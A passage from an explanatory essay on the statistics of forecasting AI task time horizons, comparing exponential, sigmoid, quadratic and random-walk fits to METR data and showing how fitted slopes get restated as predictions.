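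The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but the date of the inflection makes it possible to estimate. A sigmoid's height at the inflection is half its ceiling, so the ceiling follows from any two points on the curve. OpenAI announced o1 183 days before 6 June 2025 and o3 51 days before. On METR's original tasks o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and o3 had one of 94 minutes with the testing software METR used at the time. If the curve passes through both,

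K / (1 + e^(183r)) = 39 and K / (1 + e^(51r)) = 94

The solution is r = 0.009 per day and K = 243 minutes. The curve reaches about two hours on the day of the inflection and levels off at about four. Using 110 minutes for o3, the value in the current version of METR's paper, raises the ceiling to about five hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest AI model in the sample. On the original tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, roughly at the four-hour ceiling, but the interval was too wide to show whether the horizon exceeded it. METR's later estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, or about three times and at least four times the ceiling. These estimates use the enlarged set of tasks, but that change lengthened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%, too little to account for the gap. METR's estimate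 for Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks is lower, but still over 7 hours.

The sigmoid forecast therefore failed within months. This is evidence against a ceiling of four or five hours, but not against sigmoids in general, because one with a ceiling of a thousand hours would have fit all these measurements.

Ge and colleagues write that their goal was to highlight the fragility of forecasts of exponential growth, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, so it would also be wrong to treat the paper as a failed prediction. It did demonstrate that fragility, because a curve that fit its data excellently was soon wrong by a factor of three. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps the same statement of purpose and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.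 In its abstract, Ge and colleagues write that the data do not support exponential growth, which is a stronger claim than that forecasts of it are fragile.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second curve, which multiplies two sigmoids. One represents the base abilities of AI models, and the other represents reasoning, the training that lets them work through a problem before answering. When several sigmoids are all in their early stage, their growth rates add up, so their product grows exponentially. As each one levels off, it stops contributing and the total growth rate falls by a step. The product keeps growing at a constant rate only if new technologies begin to contribute as fast as old ones level off.

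On this account, extending the straight line on METR's chart assumes a steady supply of breakthroughs. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and the curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before it flattens. The paper acknowledges that multiplying the sigmoids is an assumption. The number of sigmoids is also an assumption, and a third one starting in 2026 would postpone the plateau without changing the fit to earlier data.

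### Four shapes with nearly the same score

A fairer comparison fits every curve to the same data by the same procedure. Moss does this in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis whose estimate of the doubling time agreed with METR's. The four fits treat tasks the same way and differ only in how ability changes over time. Ability follows a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way) or a saturating S-curve. A straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially.

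Moss scores each of the four fits by how well it predicts outcomes it was not fitted to. The score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the fit gives it when based on the rest of the data, and these scores are summed over all outcomes. The best and worst totals differ by about 6 points over thousands of runs, which Moss treats as a tie. The forecasts differ much more. The table shows when each fit predicts the 50% horizon will reach a month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals.

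| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

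The choice of curve matters more the further the trend is extrapolated. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon, with overlapping intervals, and two years and seven months apart for a 125-year horizon. The gap grows because there are between ten and eleven doublings from one month to 125 years, which take almost four years on the straight line and about two on the quadratic.

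Each of these intervals assumes that its curve has the right shape. The straight line gives a 28-month range for the 125-year date. Allowing for either the straight line or the quadratic widens the range to 2028 to 2033, and giving the saturating curve any real weight leaves a substantial chance that there is no such date.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis left out AI models from before 2023. He expected a straight line or a power law that bends only slightly upwards to fit better once they were included. When Moss refitted the curves to all available data, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points, so the extra data did not help to identify the best curve. The full data also has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss did not try a line with a break in it.

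The fitted power law bends upwards, and Moss notes that under this curve the data do not support growth slower than exponential. However, the saturating curve, which eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential, predicts held-out results about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date stayed where the prior assumptions had put it, so the data contained practically no information about it.

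The shape also affects how much other errors matter. Moss calculates dates for an 80% success rate under two definitions, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and a stricter one for a task drawn at random. Switching to the stricter definition delays the one-month date by 20 months on the straight line but by only 11 months on the quadratic, because accelerating growth makes up lost ground faster. (Kwa and others at METR dispute how low the stricter 80% horizons come out.)

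### The price of an extra parameter

A curve with more parameters can always get closer to the points it is fitted to. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, charges for this. For a least-squares fit with sum of squared residuals S, n points and p estimated quantities (the coefficients plus the error variance),

AIC = n · ln(S/n) + 2p

and the curve with the lowest value wins. The charge of 2 per parameter is right for large samples and too low for small ones. The statisticians Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai therefore recommended a corrected version in 1989:

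AICc = AIC + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

Applied to the teaching sample, with p = 3 for the straight line and p = 4 for the quadratic in logs, the two criteria disagree:

| | Straight line in logs | Quadratic in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared residuals | 0.466 | 0.306 |
| AIC | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| AICc | 2.7 | 30.1 |

The quadratic, which forecasts 69 hours, has a slightly better AIC than the straight line but a much worse AICc. With six points, a quadratic would have to remove more than 99% of the squared error left by the straight line for AICc to justify the extra coefficient. With 12 points it would have to remove about a third, and with 100 points about 2%. AICc can't be calculated for a curve with four coefficients fitted to six points, because the denominator n − p − 1 is zero.

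An ordinary significance test leads to the same conclusion as AICc here. The estimate of c is 1.25 times its standard error, and with three degrees of freedom it would have to be 3.2 times its standard error to be significant.

The same arithmetic supports the decision of Kwa and colleagues to keep to two parameters for 12 frontier models. One alternative they decided against is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially:

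log h = a + b · e^(c·(t + d))

When c is small, this curve is almost a straight line, so it never fits much worse than the exponential and usually fits a little better.

AIC can also compare fits to minutes with fits to logarithms, if both are first expressed as probabilities for the horizons in minutes. For a fit to natural logarithms, that means adding 2 · Σ ln h to the first term of the formula. Before the penalty for parameters, the exponential fitted to logarithms scores 32.0 on the teaching sample, the sigmoid fitted to minutes 32.7, and the exponential fitted to minutes 35.1, where lower is better. The sigmoid therefore loses its advantage when the exponential is fitted to logarithms, even though the sigmoid has an extra coefficient. A fit in minutes assumes that errors are as large for GPT-4 as for Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of an hour here, which is odd because GPT-4's horizon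 is only three and a half minutes.

A good AICc is a reason to expect a curve to predict new observations like those in the sample. But 2030 is far outside the sample, and by then a bend too small to justify an extra parameter can dominate the forecast. Dropping the quadratic term assumes that c is zero, while the 95% interval for c in the teaching sample includes both strong acceleration and a slowdown.

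### When the curvature is an assumption

Forecasters who expect the trend to bend need another basis for predicting it. One option is to replace the date on the horizontal axis with a cause of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the growth of the time horizon to the growth of computing power. As long as compute grows exponentially, this gives the same straight line as a fit to dates, so the two models are hard to tell apart using past data. Their forecasts differ once compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper finds substantial delays compared with simple extrapolation, including a delay of years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

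The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes a bend in the other direction. Its simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), starts from METR's trend and adds possible slowdowns in compute and labour, the automation of AI research, and a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Call this parameter d. If the first doubling takes a time T, the next takes T·d, the one after that T·d², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

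T · (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If d = 1, every doubling takes equally long and the trend is exponential. If d is below 1, the total time for n doublings stays below T/(1 − d) however large n gets, so the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve is again the hyperbola, with q = −ln 2/ln d. For example, d = 0.92 gives q = 8.3.

To isolate the effect of d, we fix the starting point at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and the first doubling time at 153 days. Reaching 125 years of working time then takes 15.5 doublings.

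| d | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | June 2028 | September 2028 |
| 0.92 | September 2029 | February 2031 |
| 1 | May 2032 | never |
| 1.08 | late 2037 | never |

The simulation's own dates respond even more strongly to d, because it applies d to effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) instead of calendar time and includes feedback from AI systems that speed up research. One user reported that raising d from 0.92 to 1 with the default settings moved the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters meant to reproduce a faster scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, reports that changing d can move the date of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

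In the quadratic fit, the doubling time falls from 220 days at GPT-4 to 112 days at Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to a d of about 0.90. Six AI models are too few to estimate d precisely, and the interval for the curvature also allows values of d above 1.

The AI Futures Project bases its choice of curve mainly on the argument that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon must therefore become infinite at some point, and an exponential never does. Kwa and colleagues accept a version of this argument. If an AI system could do every task that human experts can, at the required success rate, its horizon would be infinite by definition.

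One objection is that long tasks also test reliability. Suppose an AI system has a small, constant chance λ per hour of making an error it can't recover from. Its success rate on a task of t hours is at most e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is at most ln 2/λ. This can be very long, but it is finite unless λ is zero. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI systems fail at long tasks because the tasks have many steps or because they contain harder steps. METR's long tasks have both.

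Even if the argument about the end point is correct, it doesn't establish when the bend begins. A horizon could double at a constant pace until 2035 and only then start doubling faster. A d of 0.92 from the start means that each doubling is already 8% easier than the last, which is a much stronger claim. The AI Futures Project calls the matter confusing in its description of the simulation, lets users choose an exponential or slower trend, and says that many of the parameters are intuitive guesses.

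Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d at all. His alternative model leaves out the time horizon and has 8 parameters instead of 33. He assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute, with no acceleration built in, and still gets a median of 2032 for 99% automation. He takes this as a sign that the larger simulation's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. But his result also depends on an assumed curve. The steepness of his sigmoid is one of the two parameters that change the date most, and he calls his parameter ranges "basically educated guesses".

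## How wide a forecast interval should be

A fitted curve gives a single number for each future date. Even if the curve is the right one, that number will usually be off, because the curve's coefficients are estimates and individual AI models scatter around it. For a straight line, standard formulas give a confidence interval for the average across models at a given date and a wider prediction interval for an individual model.

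### The height of the line and the next AI model

The confidence interval is a range for the height of the true line at some date, that is, for the expected value of log₂ h. The prediction interval is a range for the measured horizon of one new AI model released on that date. With x₀ for the date and ŷ₀ for the height of the fitted line there, the 95% intervals are

confidence interval: ŷ₀ ± t · s · √( 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ (x − x̄)² )

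prediction interval: ŷ₀ ± t · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ (x − x̄)² )

For the six AI models of the worked example, the multiplier t is 2.78 and the residual standard deviation s is 0.341 doublings.

The terms under the root come from writing the forecast as ŷ₀ = ȳ + b·(x₀ − x̄), which is possible because the line passes through the point of averages. The average ȳ has variance σ²/n, which gives the term 1/n. The slope b has variance σ²/Σ (x − x̄)², and the forecast multiplies its error by the distance from the average date, which gives the last term. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The extra 1 in the prediction interval accounts for the new AI model's own deviation from the line.

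As the sample grows, the confidence interval shrinks toward zero, but the prediction interval still has to cover the scatter of individual models around the trend. If that scatter stayed as large as it is in this sample, the prediction interval would extend a factor of 1.6 in each direction even with data on thousands of models.

The table gives both intervals for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and for 24 November 2026, a year after the last point in the sample.

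| | 5 February 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average date | 369 days | 661 days |
| Term for the height of the line | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Term for the slope | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Term for the new AI model's scatter | 1 | 1 |
| Horizon on the line | 6.7 hours | 25 hours |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4 to 10 hours | 14 to 47 hours |
| 95% prediction interval | 3.1 to 14.5 hours | 10 to 62 hours |

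In February 2026, most of the uncertainty about a new AI model comes from the scatter of individual models around the trend. The variance due to uncertainty in the slope grows with the square of the distance from the sample's mean release date, and it exceeds the variance due to scatter from late March 2027. The interval widens almost in proportion to that distance only much further out.

### Claude Opus 4.6 against its forecast

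METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, which is outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. If all the assumptions hold, about one new AI model in five should fall outside the confidence interval on that date, because that interval covers uncertainty about the trend line, not the scatter of individual models around it. Someone who mistook it for a forecast of the next data point would have concluded that the trend had broken.

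However, this comparison makes the line look slightly more accurate than it was, because METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 postdates its correction of 3 March 2026, whereas the six horizons in the sample predate it. METR's first, uncorrected estimate was about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, as the news site Aigazine reported. That estimate is almost exactly at the upper limit of the prediction interval. Correcting the sample instead, with the evenly growing reduction assumed earlier (up to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5), changes the prediction interval to 3.0 to 11 hours, which puts 12 hours just above it.

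One such miss is weak evidence of faster growth. The formula assumes that the new horizon was measured as precisely as the old ones, but it was measured less precisely. Its interval of 6 to 98 hours implies a standard deviation of about one doubling, roughly twice that of the AI models in the sample. Using that standard deviation instead of the sample's scatter would widen the prediction interval to roughly 1.6 to 28 hours.

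The interval also depends heavily on GPT-4, for the same reasons the slope does. Without GPT-4, the forecast for February 2026 is 8.9 hours, with a prediction interval of 3.1 to 25 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's result is well within that interval. The forecast for November 2026 is 50 hours, with an interval of 8 to 310 hours. The five remaining AI models cover only nine months, so the slope term for a date in November 2026 rises from 0.71 to 6.0.

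It may be impossible to say whether the one-year forecast came true. Most of its range of 10 to 62 hours is above 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable, and METR's set contains no task longer than 30 hours. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update dated 20 November 2026, four days before the forecast date, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

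### If shocks do not fade

The regression formulas assume that each AI model's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 is far above the line, the forecast for the next AI model is still close to the line. This assumption seems doubtful for a technology. When a company finds a better way to train AI models, it can still use that method for its next release, and its competitors tend to adopt it too.

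Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore replaced the line with a random walk with drift when they forecast the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. With y for the logarithm of the cost in year t,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and nₜ is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. Applying the equation τ times in a row gives

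yₜ₊τ = yₜ + μ·τ + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

If all shocks were zero, this would be the usual straight line. Otherwise, the cost in year t + τ includes the full effect of every shock up to then.

The forecast starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. When the changes are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out:

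μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m

The estimated drift therefore depends only on the first and last points, whereas least squares uses all of them. It is the right estimate if shocks are permanent, because the values in the middle of the series then add no information about μ beyond what the two ends provide. The middle values matter only for estimating K.

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves two errors:

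error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The estimated drift is an average of m independent changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by τ makes that K²·τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K² each, or K²·τ together. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

One complication is left, which is that the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes. If the shocks are normally distributed, the error divided by the estimate K̂ and by √(τ + τ²/m) follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of that distribution is (m − 1)/(m − 3). In units of the estimated yearly noise variance, the mean squared error is therefore

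(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

and the formula requires m to be greater than 3. For forecasts five years ahead it gives:

| | m = 5 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/m | 5 | 1.6 |
| Factor for estimating the noise | 2 | 1.15 |
| Mean squared error | 20 | 7.6 |
| Typical error, in yearly shocks | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Farmer and Lafond estimate the yearly shocks for solar panels at 0.15 in natural logarithms, so a typical error of 4.5 shocks means missing the price by a factor of about 2, and an error of 2.8 shocks means missing it by a factor of 1.5. Extra years of data reduce the error in the drift and the factor for the noise, but not the 5 in the top row. A straight-line fit omits that row because it assumes that shocks fade at once, which is the main reason its intervals are narrower at long range.

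### A test on 53 technologies

A handful of data points can't show whether shocks fade. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem. Their series were often only 15 or 20 years long, and they judged most of them much too short for the usual statistical tests. They therefore assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of process, each with its own μ and K, and pooled the forecast errors. They divided each error by the estimated noise of its technology, so that errors for technologies as different as transistors and polystyrene could be compared.

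They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each one, they took every possible starting year, estimated drift and noise from the previous five yearly changes (six data points, as in the worked example), and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecast range much as τ + τ²/m says they should, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

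yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θ·vₜ₋₁

Over long ranges this multiplies the variance of the error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors then match the observed ones at nearly all ranges from one to 20 years.

That match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which their own test rejects. Something else may well be adding to the errors, such as changes in the drift. Still, a single value of θ correctly describes how the errors grow over 20 different ranges, which choosing θ to fit did not guarantee. They also found that longer windows, up to 16 yearly changes, reduced the errors about as much as they should if the drift is constant. Whatever causes the doubling, an interval from the simple formula needs to be about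 1.4 times as wide in logarithms.

At longer ranges, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that there were fewer technologies to test it on.

The choice of technologies makes the results look better than a forecaster could have managed at the time. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved, and they tested for improvement over each whole series, including the years they then forecast. This excluded crude oil, whose price had no overall trend, and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, though a forecaster in 1975 would not have known to leave out nuclear power.

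Out-of-sample errors are a much better guide to the width of an interval than residuals. Fitting a trend minimises its residuals, so they tend to be smaller than forecast errors, and Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies in which intervals based on residuals were too narrow. The trends of several of their technologies changed abruptly, and the out-of-sample errors they counted include the effects of those breaks, which the regression formula has no term for.

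Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic interval can be. It uses 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and θ = 0.63. The central forecast is a price drop of more than 80% between 2013 and 2030, but the same calculation gives a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Replacing time with experience

A natural way to narrow the interval would be to forecast from a cause of progress instead of the calendar. The classic candidate is the experience curve, on which the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the test with such curves for 51 of the 53 technologies. Let X be the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production. Their equation is

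yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω·Xₜ + shock

They fitted changes rather than levels partly because about half of the fits to levels showed the warning sign of a spurious regression, a Durbin–Watson statistic below the R-squared. The variance of the forecast error is the shock variance times

τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)

If production grows at a steady rate r, the second term is (τ·r)²/(m·r²) = τ²/m, and the formula is the same as before.

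Forecasts from the experience curves were only slightly better than forecasts based on the date alone, even though Lafond and colleagues gave the curves the true future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years and looks like an exponential trend. It therefore adds almost no information beyond the date. For solar panels, the two methods gave practically the same forecast.

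The same should hold for forecasts of AI that use training compute instead of the date. As long as compute grows steadily, their intervals are unlikely to be much narrower than those of forecasts based on the date. By the formula above, halving the future growth of compute would cut the slope-related part of the error variance to a quarter, provided that compute drives progress. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link between production and costs is not established.

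### The six AI models as a random walk

To apply the random walk to AI models, we must allow for irregular release dates. The simplest way is to let the variance of a shock grow in proportion to the time between two releases. The drift is again the total change divided by the total time, which gives a doubling every 151 days, close to the least-squares estimate of 153. The steps between releases imply shocks of about 1.4 doublings a year. Both kinds of forecast appear below with 95% prediction intervals.

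| | 5 February 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, six AI models | 6.7 hours (3.1 to 14.5) | 25 hours (10 to 62) |
| Straight line, without GPT-4 | 8.9 hours (3.1 to 25) | 50 hours (8 to 310) |
| Random walk, six AI models | 7.5 hours (2.2 to 25) | 28 hours (1.3 to 630) |

The line and the random walk fitted to all six AI models give similar central forecasts, but the random walk's interval a year ahead is far wider. Its lower limit is well below the horizon Claude Opus 4.5 already had.

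The random walk's interval is probably too wide. About three quarters of the estimated shock variance comes from two steps that together last 87 days, the jump to o3 and the drop from o3 to Claude Opus 4. A single measurement of o3 that was too high would produce the same rise and fall. The random walk treats both steps as real, permanent changes in the horizon and scales their variance up to a year.

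The longer record implies smaller shocks. We can estimate their size by solving the earlier approximation for the R-squared of a random walk with drift, 1 − 0.8·(σ/μ)²/n, for σ. METR's first trend had an R-squared of 0.96 to 0.98 over six years, which implies shocks of 0.7 to 1.0 doublings a year, even if none of the scatter is measurement error. With shocks of 0.8 doublings, the interval for November 2026 would be about 8 to 100 hours.

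Evidence from other technologies suggests a wider interval. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the larger its shocks are. At the growth rate of the time horizon, their two fits of that relationship give yearly shocks of 1.1 and 1.9 doublings. But this is itself an extrapolation, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only half as fast. For the six AI models, a range of roughly 8 to 100 hours seems more sensible than either 10 to 62 or 1.3 to 630. It may still be somewhat narrow, because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

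### How AI data differ from cost data

An error in the latest measurement affects the random-walk forecast far more than the straight-line forecast. If METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 one doubling too high, the straight-line forecast for a year later rises by 0.48 of a doubling. The random-walk forecast rises by 1.37 doublings, one because it starts from that AI model's measured horizon and 0.37 because the estimated drift also rises. This is a modest problem for yearly costs of a chemical, but a serious one for horizons that METR knows only to within a factor of about two in each direction, and a good reason not to drop the line entirely. An analyst could combine the two approaches by assuming permanent shocks plus measurement errors that fade, but could hardly tell the shocks from the errors with only six points.

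Many AI trends also include only the models that set records. Records tend to be lucky measurements, so a random walk that starts from one starts too high, and a series of records omits the downward shocks. Leaving out Claude Opus 4, the only AI model in the sample that didn't set a record, lowers the estimated size of the shocks from 1.4 to 1.1 doublings a year. An interval fitted to records is at best a forecast of the next record, and is little help in predicting the next AI model that a company releases.

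The random walk also assumes that a doubling of the time horizon is the same kind of step everywhere on the scale, but Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally large improvements. Prices in dollars per watt don't have this problem, because the unit is the same in any year. If horizons change more easily in their lower range, estimates from that range will overstate both the later drift and the size of later jumps.

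Pooling is the hardest part to apply to AI. Farmer and Lafond could check their intervals because they had dozens of technologies, and they removed series that were too similar. AI researchers have plenty of benchmarks, but these mostly test the same few AI models from the same few companies. A new training method would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and the forecasts would all miss in the same direction. Fifty benchmarks therefore provide much less information about forecast errors than fifty technologies do. The factor of 1.4 needed to widen the cost intervals is perhaps the best available guess for AI, but nobody has shown that it applies there.

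### Medians and means

The forecasts above are made for the logarithm of the horizon and then converted back into hours, which gives a median rather than a mean. The conversion keeps all values in the same order, so percentiles, including the median and the limits of an interval, can be converted directly. The mean in hours is higher than the converted mean of the logarithms, because high outcomes are further from the middle in hours than low ones. For example, if a horizon is equally likely to be 10 or 40 hours, the midpoint of the logarithms converts to 20 hours, but the mean is 25 hours.

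If the forecast for log₂ h has a normal distribution with standard deviation d, in doublings, then

mean = median · e^((0.693·d)²/2)

For the straight-line forecast for November 2026, d is 0.47 and the mean is only 5% above the median. For the random walk with large shocks, d is 1.6, the median is 28 hours and the mean is about 53 hours. In the solar forecast, the mean price in 2030 is about 70% above the median.

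Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance. A stronger reason to do so with small samples is that the mean of the horizon h becomes infinite, even for a forecast one day ahead, once a forecaster uses the fat-tailed Student's t distribution to allow for uncertainty in the noise. Averaging the horizons from thousands of simulated futures will still give a finite number, but it will depend mostly on the few most extreme runs.

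## How a fitted slope gets read as a prediction

A forecaster can also choose a horizon and ask when the line will reach it. The best-known crossing date of this kind in AI comes from METR's first paper, in which Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI models would reach a horizon of one month of working time (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (In the paper's introduction, the upper end is mid-2031.) A line fitted only to the AI models of 2024 and 2025 reaches that horizon around early 2027.

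They picked a month partly because new employees begin to justify their pay after about that long. They also cite Richard Ngo's argument that if an AI could outdo most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task, it would surpass humans at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. A footnote clarifies that their own forecast covers only software tasks, at a 50% success rate.

The interval comes from refitting the line to randomly altered copies of the data, so it reflects measurement noise and the small number of AI models. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for "the majority of our uncertainty". In the abstract, they also make the forecast conditional on the results carrying over to real software tasks.

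### How others restated the forecast

METR's summary for general readers, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), already omitted some of these conditions from its opening paragraph. There, METR writes that extrapolation predicts "in under five years" AI agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, without mentioning the condition about real-world tasks. Further down, METR adds "if the measured trend from the past 6 years continues" and warns that the fit itself could be substantially wrong. West (2025), one of the paper's lead authors, posted a copy of the summary under the title *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with "in under a decade" in the same place. The paper also mentions a decade, but to allow for the possibility that all the horizons are wrong by a factor of ten.

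In a later pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR writes that AI agents "may match human researchers" at months-long research projects in under a decade, "if recent trends hold". This forecast includes the condition again, but it is about research projects instead of software tasks, and about matching human researchers instead of succeeding 50% of the time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also made its forecast conditional, stating that if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. It assumed a doubling roughly every four months, not every seven. At that rate, if an AI model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, a successor would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, about nine months later. The arithmetic is correct, but METR's measurements stop being reliable at the 16-hour starting point.

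Press reports left out more detail. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributes to METR the finding that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, without mentioning task length, success rate or software in that sentence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, but it was seven. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, while doubling every four months is 8-fold. A reader who thinks the original figure was four months will not realise that the estimate has changed.

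Academic authors can also read a fitted slope as a prediction. O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate that AI will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, treating a tripling of the horizon as a tripling of capability. They caution, in a single clause, that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

The METR chart became a standard argument among forecasters. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and business people reposting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who infers future progress from past growth: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines."

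Specialists often use the word "naive" when they turn a fitted slope into a prediction, as Kwa and colleagues did in their introduction. After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* likewise offers "a naive extrapolation" that puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, possibly less than a year away. To a specialist, the word means that the calculation assumes nothing else changes, but readers can easily skip it and take away only the date.

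### From "if the trend continues" to "it will"

The extrapolation applies a growth rate measured over six years to the next four. This assumes that growth was steady in the past and that its causes will persist. Steady past growth is already doubtful, because METR's doubling time depends on the start date of the fit. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and applies each of METR's three doubling times. The last column shows the forecasts if the true horizon was half what METR measured.

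| Line begins in | Doubling time | One-month horizon | If the true starting horizon was 160 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | May 2027 |

The choice of start year moves the forecast date by 17 months. The effect was even larger in METR's first analysis, where fitting only the data from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about two and a half years, more than the width of the 80% interval.

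The second requirement, that the causes persist, needs a probability of its own, and a fit can't supply one. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing until the crossing date. If it continues, the date falls inside the 80% interval with a probability of 0.8. If it doesn't, the date might still land there by luck, say with a probability of 0.3. Altogether that makes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

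so the 80% interval is really a 60% interval. The inputs are invented, but anyone who removes the "if" from the forecast has in effect set the first of them to 1.

If the trend breaks, the date could be earlier or later than forecast. Kwa and colleagues thought that training AI models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed the trend up, while limits on computing power could slow it down.

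### Errors in the slope and errors in the level

With h for the starting horizon, H for the threshold and T for the doubling time, the time until the crossing is

D = T · log₂(H/h)

In METR's example from the first section, h is o1's 39 minutes and T is 218 days, so log₂(10,020/39) is 8.0 and D is 4.8 years. Doubling T doubles D, adding 4.8 years, while halving h adds one doubling time, or 0.6 years.

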